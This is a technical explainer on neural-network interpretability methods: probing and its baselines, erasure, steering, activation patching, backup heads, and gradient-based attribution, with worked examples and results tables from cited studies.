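A probe can fail because the researcher described the property differently from the way the network stores it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move.

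The two descriptions carry the same information if you know whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't convert one into the other. If "mine" is 1 and "yours" is −1, and the turn is 1 for black and −1 for white, then a piece is black when the product of the two numbers is 1. No weighted sum of the two numbers gives their product, so a linear probe fails even if the layer holds both perfectly, while a nonlinear probe could multiply them.

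Cyclic properties cause a similar problem. Lee and colleagues list studies in which language models represent the days of the week as a ring. A linear probe that numbers the days from 1 to 7 has to jump from 7 back to 1 between two neighbouring points. Two probes, one for each coordinate of the ring, would avoid the jump.

### Control tasks and selectivity

High probe accuracy shows that a layer's activations are enough to predict the labels on this kind of data. Some of that accuracy may come from what the probe learned in training. For example, most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that can identify words from their activations can memorise the part of speech for each one.

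John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and interpreting probes with control tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always get label 7 and "run" label 12. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

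Suppose two probes both identify parts of speech with 95% accuracy, but the first scores 60% on the random labels and the second scores 90%. Their selectivities are 35 and 5 percentage points. The second probe can memorise so well that its 95% accuracy is weak evidence of how the layer organises grammar.

Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, were not selective. Dropout, a common restriction that randomly switches off units during training, did not make small-network probes more selective, though other restrictions did. The choice of measure could also change which layer looked best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech, but those on its second layer were considerably more selective.

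A control task checks only for memorisation. The layer's size can still let a selective probe succeed on a network that has learned nothing.

### Simple and expressive probes

Selectivity favours simple probes, but Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complicated. They treat probing as a way to estimate how much information a layer holds about a property. Any probe may miss some of that information, so its estimate is a lower bound.

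A network computes its hidden layers from the input text, so no layer can hold more information about a property than the text does. Processing can change how easy the information is to extract, though, and restricting probes to linear ones is one rough way to measure that.

But linear probes can also miss information that the network uses. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to divide numbers in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round at 97. They replaced its usual linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. In some runs this output network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe worked too.

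Saurez and colleagues conclude that linear probes work on ordinary transformers because many of the steps that pass information along are linear. They prove that if a linear step reads a feature, the feature must lie along directions that stay the same in every context. This follows almost directly from the definition of a linear read, and it doesn't cover information that only nonlinear steps extract. Lee and colleagues similarly object that researchers cite two earlier proofs to support claims about middle layers, although those proofs apply only to a model's last layer.

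Whether a strong or a restricted probe is better depends on the purpose. To find out whether private details could leak from a model's activations, it makes sense to use the strongest probe available, because an attacker would. A claim about how a network organises its knowledge needs a restricted probe and a baseline to compare it with.

### Why random networks pass the test

Researchers can compare how well a probe works on a trained network and on a network of the same design with random weights. If it works equally well on both, training did not make the property readable.

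Probes often work surprisingly well on random networks. The two-pixel network is a small example, since its weights did not come from training, but its two active units still gave two equations in two unknowns, enough to recover both pixels. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* why the same happens in wide networks. Each random unit computes an arbitrary curved function of the input. A weighted sum of enough of these curves can come close to almost any smooth function, much as a sum of enough waves can trace almost any shape. A linear probe is a weighted sum, so with enough random units it can read almost any smoothly varying property.

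Their proof uses a standard result about random features. For *k* properties and *d* random units, the best linear readout has an expected squared error of at most

*kK*²*R*²/*d*

where *K* is a limit on the size of each unit's output and *R* measures how complicated the properties are as functions of the input. (This *R* is unrelated to the score *R*².) Doubling the number of units halves this limit. The result shows that a good readout exists, though a probe still needs enough data to find it.

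A probe can therefore succeed on two very different kinds of layer. In one, which Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, the properties account for most of the variation in the activations. In the other, they are a small part of a large collection of features. Suppose a layer has 100 units that all vary by the same amount. Two of them copy the two properties, and the other 98 vary for unrelated reasons. A probe can predict both properties perfectly (*R*² = 1) from the activations, but the properties predict only 2% of the variation in the activations.

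### Three diagnostics

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests to tell these cases apart:

- *Reverse predictivity* fits a linear model from the properties to the activations and measures how much of the activations' variation it explains. In the example above, the answer is 0.02.
- *Spectral concentration* asks whether the properties lie along the directions in which the activations vary most, known as the leading principal components. It takes as many of these as there are independent properties, rescales them to vary equally, and averages the share of each that the properties predict.
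- *Transfer* trains a probe under one condition and tests it under another, such as a different style of drawing.

Reverse predictivity also has a ceiling. Twelve properties can explain variation in at most 12 directions, so the score cannot exceed the share of variation in the 12 leading components. Dividing the score by this ceiling makes networks easier to compare.

Low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen properties, but high scores don't prove that one exists. Because all three tests are linear, a network that accurately stores a property along a curve will also score low.

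They first tried the tests in a simulation with a known answer, given by two hidden factors, each between −1 and 1. A fixed set of 256 random waves turned these factors into the input to a small ReLU network. Some networks kept their random weights, while others were trained to output the factors through a linear readout. Some of the trained networks also had weight decay, a penalty on large weights. To test transfer, they trained the probe on points near the centre of the range and tested it on points further out. The table gives results for networks 1,024 units wide.

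| Network | Probe *R*² | Reverse *R*² | Spectral concentration | Transfer *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.00 | 0.79 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ordinary probe doesn't distinguish the three networks, since it was already close to perfect on random networks about 100 units wide. Reverse predictivity separates them clearly, and shows that training a network to report two factors need not produce a layer devoted to them. A low-variance direction works as well as any other if the readout can use large weights, though weight decay discourages large weights. Spectral concentration was less reliable. For random networks it rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at 1,024, so it became less useful for identifying them as width increased.

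### Results on DINOv3

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. They drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Wild West. Every scene contained four people and two animals, and the same list of numbers set the layout in both styles. The properties were the 12 coordinates of the people and animals. The comparison network had the same design but random weights.

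| Measure | DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Probe *R*², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Probe *R*², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse *R*² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true positions, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The first four rows use the classification token, and the last two use the average of the patch tokens.

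The first two rows show how easily a baseline can be unfair. The probes were trained with the usual penalty on large weights. The random network's activations varied far less than DINOv3's, so its probes needed larger weights and were penalized more heavily. Choosing the penalty separately for each network doubled the random network's score.

Reverse predictivity separates the two networks more sharply. The positions account for roughly ten times as large a share of the variation in DINOv3 as in the random network. DINOv3 is still far from a linear world model, since its score in the underwater scenes was only 35% of its ceiling. Larger models in the DINOv3 family gave more accurate probes, but the positions accounted for a smaller share of their variation. That is reasonable, since a general-purpose network has many other things to represent.

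Kutluozen and colleagues consider the transfer result the strongest because the gap between trained and random weights persists when the style changes. But the correlation shows only that the probe roughly preserved the order of the positions in the new style. Its actual predictions were useless (*R*² fell as low as −58.8) until the researchers rescaled them using examples from that style. After rescaling, *R*² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. Another model, CLIP, transferred hardly better than its random version, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.31.

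In their appendix, a linear probe on the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 × 32, recovered the positions with an *R*² of 0.995, better than any network they tested. The pixels also reached 42% of their ceiling for reverse predictivity, averaged over both styles, against 31% for DINOv3's classification token and 47% for its patch tokens. So neither a successful probe nor a respectable reverse score shows that a network computed the objects' positions, because both can come from information that was just as accessible in the image. A probing study therefore needs both the raw input and a random network as baselines.

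Other datasets support this caution. On dSprites, a set of simple white shapes, the random version of DINOv3 had a reverse *R*² of 0.61 and the trained one 0.09. These images vary in few ways apart from the labelled properties, so a network that roughly preserves its input scores well. In two of six comparisons on such datasets, changing how the researchers encoded the properties as numbers changed which network scored higher. On photographs of celebrities, the results were closer to those for the drawn scenes, with trained networks reaching 28–36% of their ceiling and random ones 7–11%.

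### When superposition defeats a probe

A probe can also miss a property that the layer represents. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts.

Suppose the five concepts, A to E, point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The two activations are (1, 0) when only A is present, (0.31, 0.95) for B and (0.31, −0.95) for E. When several concepts are present, their activations add up. If concepts appear one at a time, a linear probe can recognise each one.

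When B and E appear together, the activation vector is (0.62, 0), which points in the same direction as A. A probe along A's direction gives 0.62 and may indicate A by mistake. A probe along B's direction gives only 0.19, compared with 1 when B appears alone.

Better weights would not help. The point (0.62, 0) lies on the line between (0, 0), where no concept is present, and (1, 0), where only A is. A linear probe's output changes at a steady rate along this line, so if it is correctly below the threshold for B at both ends, it is also below the threshold at (0.62, 0), and the probe misses B. This happens even though the layer is linear and just adds up one direction for each concept. A nonlinear probe could pick out (0.62, 0) if concepts were always fully on or off. If A can also appear at a strength of 0.62, both cases produce the same point and no probe can separate them.

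Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation. Their diagnostics, reverse predictivity and spectral concentration, don't solve this problem because they give little weight to overlapping directions with small variance.

Sparse autoencoders are a common response to superposition. They learn a large set of directions from unlabelled activations and represent each hidden state as a combination of a few of them. In principle, this can separate concepts that a linear probe confuses. But Saurez and colleagues cite evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simple linear methods at predicting labelled properties. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, so their directions can overlap much less than in the pentagon. Most concepts are also absent most of the time.

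### Single neurons and directions

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to look for directions partly because individual neurons had proved hard to interpret. In transformers, "neuron" usually means a unit in the small network that follows attention. Many neurons each seemed to respond to unrelated things, and superposition was the leading explanation.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this view in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A famous neuron in an image classifier fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata argues that it detects a V-shaped outline, because it also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames. Another neuron, in a language model, responded to "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. According to the extracts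 in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, the addresses contained "pr" words once decoded.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a figure of about 70% for the much older GPT-2 XL, based on a random sample of 500 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata's earlier project interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. These figures don't measure the same thing, and thezvi warns against reading them as a jump from 1.7% to 90%.

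In further support, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. They used gradients to trace computations through the neurons.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that some of the examples still look like mixtures. The objection is serious because a sufficiently broad description can fit almost any set of inputs. A stricter test would be whether the description predicts when the neuron fires on new inputs, including inputs chosen to make the prediction fail. Nanda also doubts that understanding most of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture, since neurons may do something quite different in combination.

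If the findings hold up, they make probes easier to interpret. A probe's weights show which neurons in a layer it relies on, and researchers could check whether those neurons' meanings fit the property the probe is meant to detect. This check could reveal that a probe for "deception" mostly reads neurons for some topic that happened to accompany deception in the training examples. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2019 that already used probe weights to pick out relevant neurons.

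Researchers would still need directions even if every neuron were readable, because the property they care about may have no neuron of its own. Cammarata, for example, expects deception to be built from many smaller parts, which a probe would have to combine. In addition, most probes of language models read the hidden state that the layers pass along, rather than the neurons. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons but a hidden state of 1,600 numbers, so the neurons' contributions to it have to overlap. A probe on the hidden state can therefore confuse one neuron's contribution with another's, even if every neuron has a single clear meaning.

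## Whether the network uses what its hidden layers contain

Suppose a hidden layer has two units, *h*₁ and *h*₂. The network's output is 3*h*₁, and *h*₂ is 1 for red objects and 0 for all others. A probe can tell perfectly from *h*₂ whether an object is red. But no later step uses *h*₂, so changing its value has no effect on the output.

A property is present in a layer if a probe can recover it from the activations. The network uses the property if changing it, while leaving everything else in the layer the same, would change the output. A probe's accuracy is evidence only that the property is present. To test whether the network uses it, researchers must intervene by altering the activations during a run and observing the output. They can erase the property, push the activations towards a different value of it, or copy in activations from another input. With all of these methods, it is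 difficult to avoid changing other things in the layer.

### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by removing a property from a layer and measuring how much worse the network performs. They start from a linear probe, whose weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations. For a property with two values, Barez and colleagues write the removal of that direction from a list of activations *h* as

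*h̃* = *h* − (*h*·*w*/‖*w*‖²) *w*

In the two-unit example, the colour probe has *w* = (0, 1), so activations of (2, 1) become (2, 0). The colour is gone but the output is still 6, which correctly indicates that the network does not use the colour.

After one direction is removed from a real layer, a new probe can often find the same property along another. Elazar and colleagues therefore keep training probes and removing their directions until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. They then run the rest of the network on what remains.

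They tried this just before the word-prediction layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. The input included the words BERT had to predict, and it got 94% of them right before any erasure. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
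|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

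Probes detected the start and end of phrases well, but erasing either did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation (0.09) with the damage from erasure, though six is a small sample. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may use the phrase boundaries and that the information is left over by this point.

The main objection to erasure is that it can also remove other information correlated with the property. Suppose that red objects in the two-unit example also tend to have a higher *h*₁. After the first pass removes *h*₂, a new probe can still predict the colour from *h*₁ better than chance. The procedure then removes *h*₁ as well, and the output falls to zero, so the network appears to use colour.

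The random control addresses this only partly. BERT's hidden state has 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and the gap between 7.1% and 12.3% is weak evidence about grammatical relations in particular. In another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the erasure destroyed other information too.

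In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment on three of the properties and compared the original erasure method with more precise ones. One of these, LEACE, provably removes all the linear information about a property. It removed only 12 to 45 directions, while the original method removed 240 to 779. The table gives the percentage of words correct, with the result of random removal in brackets.

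| Erasure method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 types | Part of speech, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than erasure for two of the three properties, so those results are no evidence that BERT uses them. LEACE always did more damage than its random control, which supports the claim that BERT uses all three. But the effects are much smaller than they first appeared. Erasing the 12 parts of speech with LEACE lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, compared with 32 in the 2020 experiment. The ranking also changed, and the 45 parts of speech now matter more than grammatical relations.

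*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) recommends using separate probes to check whether such edits have removed the target property and preserved other properties.

When erasure has no effect, the network may still use the property. Barez and colleagues note that the network may have another copy of it or another route to the same answer. Linear erasure can also miss information that only a nonlinear step extracts. For example, a linear probe mostly failed on the network that Saurez and colleagues trained to divide numbers.

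### Moving activations along a probe's direction

Erasure shows whether performance gets worse. Steering tests a more specific prediction because it sets a property to a chosen value, so the researcher can say in advance what the output should become. The simplest version adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations: *h̃* = *h* + *αw*, where *α* controls the strength.

Much of the early evidence came from the board game Othello. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the whole board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

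Nonlinear probes on the model's hidden states recovered the board with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same model with random weights. To test whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues picked a tile and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe reported a different colour there. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

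The edit had to cover several successive layers. In one example, editing a single layer flipped the disc, but the next layer flipped it back because the rest of the network still held information about the original game.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) added a linear probe's direction at every layer instead of using gradient descent. The probes used the labels "mine" and "yours", which had made the board linearly readable. Flipping a disc this way cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and emptying a tile cut them from 2.73 to 0.02.

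They also found that the model did not rely on the board alone. Late in the game, it often identified the legal moves before the layer where the probes could first read the complete board. It may have used a shortcut, since most of the remaining empty tiles are legal moves by then. But editing the board still worked in these positions, leaving an average of 0.11 errors, so the model was still using the board.

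Interventions like these can also produce a kind of saliency map. Li and colleagues edited each tile in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move changed. For the model trained on random legal games, the map highlighted almost exactly the tiles that made the move legal. The model's input is a list of earlier moves, so an input gradient could have scored only those moves and not the tiles.

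### Unnatural activations

Steering can push activations to values that no real input produces, and the network's response there may reveal nothing about how it normally works. For example, suppose the output of the two-unit network were changed to 3*h*₁ + 5 ReLU(*h*₂ − 10). Since *h*₂ is always 0 or 1 on real inputs, the new term would always be zero and the network would still ignore colour. But steering *h*₂ to 12 would raise the output by 10, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses colour.

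*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common interventions move activations outside their natural distribution, and notes that some experiments have multiplied feature values by up to 15. It is harder to establish how often this leads to a wrong conclusion, because nobody knows the correct conclusion for an ordinary network.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, worked around this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models. Like the extra term in the example above, the pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention changed the activations enough. Liu and Chen could then turn the pathways off to check which of 1.4 million interventions had depended on them.

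The most vulnerable method was distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the answer. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that". When the method was trained on a model with planted pathways that drove units outside their normal range, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. The training rewards the right answer regardless of which pathway produces it.

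Measuring how far an intervention moved the activations did not help detect the problem. On the pronoun task, the interventions that worked through planted pathways produced activations that were, if anything, closer to natural ones than the other interventions did. Liu and Chen had more success by limiting every later unit to its range on real inputs, then measuring how much of the effect remained. But this check was unreliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

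In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one test of verb agreement, which barred the search from the directions where the real signal most likely lay. The problem seems to be rare for ordinary interventions and serious for some optimised ones, though the true rates could be higher because the check misses unusual combinations. The Othello results are hard to explain this way because an accidental pathway would have to produce the correct set of legal moves for a thousand boards.

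One remedy is to steer only through activations the network could naturally have. If a model represents the days of the week as a ring, the straight line from Monday to Thursday crosses the middle of the ring, where no day lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to the natural activations and steers along that surface instead.

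### Copying activations from another input

Activation patching takes the new activation from a real run of the network, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a direction or a strength:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the order of two names.
2. Run the network on the second input and save its activations.
3. Run it on the first input, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
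4. Measure how much the output changes, usually as a difference between two logits.

Researchers can repeat the procedure for every component to find those that matter. Barez and colleagues also describe a version that tests a probe by copying only the part of the activation along the probe's directions. If the output then shifts towards the second input's answer, the network uses information that the probe found.

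A common test case is the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Researchers have traced this behaviour to particular attention heads, the parallel units in each attention module. Three of them, the "name movers", write the correct name to the output.

Patching is easy to confuse with ablation, which removes a component, for example by setting its activation to zero. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the two can give opposite impressions of the same component. Suppose a network adds up three units and answers "Mary" if the total is positive and "John" if it is negative. Each unit is 3 for a Mary sentence and −1 for a John sentence. Copying one unit from the Mary sentence into the John sentence changes the total from −3 to 1, so patching any one unit is enough to flip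 the answer. Setting one unit to zero changes the total only from −3 to −2, so the answer stays the same and no single unit is necessary for it.

### Backup components

Some components start working only when others fail. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small. This changed the gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Someone who tested only the name movers could easily have concluded that they hardly mattered.

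This self-repair is common but incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested each attention head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. For many heads in the later layers, the parts of the model after the head partly made up for its loss, but removing the head usually still had a small effect on the output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists several proposed causes besides backup heads: normalisation rescales what is left of the hidden state, some neurons counteract the erasure, and heads that had been suppressing the correct name may weaken.

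A network whose output is the larger of *h*₁ and *h*₂ shows why backups are hard to find. If *h*₁ = 5 and *h*₂ = 4, removing *h*₂ has no effect, and the output's gradient with respect to *h*₂ is zero. A unit that did nothing would give the same results. Removing *h*₂ lowers the output, from 4 to 0, only if *h*₁ has already been removed.

Gong and colleagues use this to find backup heads. They measure the effect of removing each head, once with the name movers present and once with them gone, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. They scored the ranking by the chance that it places a known backup above another head, so 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.94, compared with 0.60 for removing heads one at a time and 0.65 for attribution patching, a gradient method explained below. The score fell to 0.40 when, instead of the name movers, they first removed other sets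 of three heads that did similar damage, so a researcher needs to know the main components before looking for their backups.

### Gradients along a concept's direction

Interventions need at least one extra run of the network for each change, whereas one backward pass gives the gradient with respect to every hidden unit. Combining that gradient with a probe's direction gives an estimate of how much the network uses the information the probe detects.

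Been Kim and colleagues introduced this idea in 2018 as testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher collects striped images and random ones, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The classifier's direction *v* is the concept activation vector. The sensitivity of the zebra logit *y* to stripes is then

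*S* = ∇ₕ*y* · *v*

which is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations *h* move along *v*. The TCAV score is the proportion of zebra images for which this rate is positive.

In the original two-unit example, the gradient of the output is (3, 0) and the colour direction is (0, 1), so the sensitivity to colour is 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. This is correct, even though the probe for colour is perfect.

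The sensitivity calculation also gives the correct result for the two-pixel network that scores cats and dogs. The gradient of the cat logit minus the dog logit with respect to the three hidden units is (2, −2, 2). The probe for the second pixel's brightness has weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the sensitivity is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

A direction trained on a small set of images may pick up something other than the concept. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), TCAV controls for this by also learning directions from random sets of images and keeping only the concepts that do better than these random-set directions.

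TCAV considers only tiny changes, so it does not push activations to unnatural values. But like other gradient methods, it can give zero sensitivity for a concept that matters if the output is saturated or another part of the network can compensate. Li and colleagues describe their Othello saliency maps as a generalisation of TCAV that replaces its linear approximation with an actual edit to the activations.

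### Attribution patching and relevance patching

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. For a component with activation *n*, the estimate is

(*n*(patch) − *n*(original)) · ∂*L*/∂*n*

where *L* is the output measure, such as a difference between logits, and the gradient comes from the original run. It is a hidden-layer version of gradient times input, with the second input as the baseline. Patching all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small takes a separate run for each head, but attribution patching covers every component with two forward passes and one backward pass.

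The estimate can be badly wrong when the activation changes a lot, and normalisation layers are one reason. In the simplest case, normalisation divides a number by its own size, so 2 becomes 1 and −2 becomes −1. Replacing 2 with −2 therefore changes the result from 1 to −1. But attribution patching predicts no change, because the gradient at 2 is zero: nearby numbers such as 2.1 also become 1.

*RelP* keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which treats the divisor as a constant. In this example, the divisor stays at 2, so the coefficient is 1/2 and the estimate is (−2 − 2)/2 = −2, which is correct. The substitution doesn't always improve the estimate. Replacing a 2 with a 4 leaves the result at 1, which matches the gradient's estimate of no change, but the LRP coefficient gives an estimated rise of 1.

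The researchers compared both estimates on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John, with the names swapped. The table gives the correlation between each estimate and real activation patching. Attribution patching is before the slash and relevance patching is after it. "MLP" is the small network that follows attention in each layer.

| Model | Hidden states | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
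|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
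| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

Relevance patching was closer in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except the one for attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The largest gains were for MLP outputs, where plain gradients were useless on GPT-2 large. For attention outputs the two methods were usually close, which is unsurprising because the researchers applied no special LRP rule to attention. Both methods did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so it is unclear how well relevance patching would work on the much larger models now in use.

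*RelP* also looked for the parts of Pythia-70M that make verbs agree with their subjects. It selected a set of sparse autoencoder features and replaced everything outside that set with average activations. Keeping about 100 features preserved most of the model's performance, whereas keeping about 1,500 neurons preserved only half. Relevance patching selected features about as well as integrated gradients with 10 steps, with less computation.

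These correlations all measure agreement with activation patching, so a method with a perfect score would also reproduce activation patching's mistakes, including its failure to detect backups. Networks with a planted rule, covered in a later section, allow a more independent test.

### Predicting the effects of steering

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared probes and attribution methods with interventions. They converted GPT-2 small's activations on sentences from film reviews into sparse autoencoder features. A linear probe on these features predicted with 76% accuracy whether a review was positive. They kept 116 features that the probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences.

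Xie and Al-Moubayed then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's output, averaging the scores over 2,000 sentences. To measure the features' real effects, they increased each one inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful". They repeated the comparison with a probe that had a hidden layer. The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the effects, first ignoring the effects' signs and then including them.

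| Score | Type of probe | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weight | Linear | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times input | Linear | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP | With a hidden layer | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | With a hidden layer | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input | With a hidden layer | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only four of the correlations (0.41, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.26) remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The linear probe's weights therefore gave some indication of the direction of a feature's effect on GPT-2, but not of its size. SHAP and integrated gradients gave a weaker indication, and only of the effect's size.

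For a linear probe, the three attribution methods are identical by construction, because each multiplies a feature's weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average. This also helps to explain why their scores did not preserve the direction of a feature's effect. When scores are averaged over many sentences, those from values above and below the feature's average nearly cancel, so the sign of the result depends largely on which sentences were in the sample. In a separate test that removed active features from 100 individual sentences, the correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14 for per-sentence SHAP scores and −0.31 for averaged scores.

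With the hidden-layer probe, the attribution methods agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much more than with the effects of steering. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. The study tested only one small model, one layer and one task, and its results for smaller random samples of features were unstable.

It also compares two different systems, because the attributions explain the probe's output while steering changes GPT-2's output. Even a perfect explanation of the probe would predict the steering effects poorly if GPT-2 did not use the same features to choose between "wonderful" and "awful".

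## What faithfulness means, and tests used when the right answer is unknown

For most trained networks, nobody knows the correct explanation, so researchers test whether an explanation has the properties a correct one should have. The properties they choose depend on what they mean by "faithful".

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. A program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones may produce convincing text, but that text need not reflect the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation especially dangerous when someone acts on it, as a judge might when a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

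This definition leaves open what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare an explanation with it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they list without endorsing:

1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
2. A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation that changes greatly between two such inputs is therefore unfaithful.
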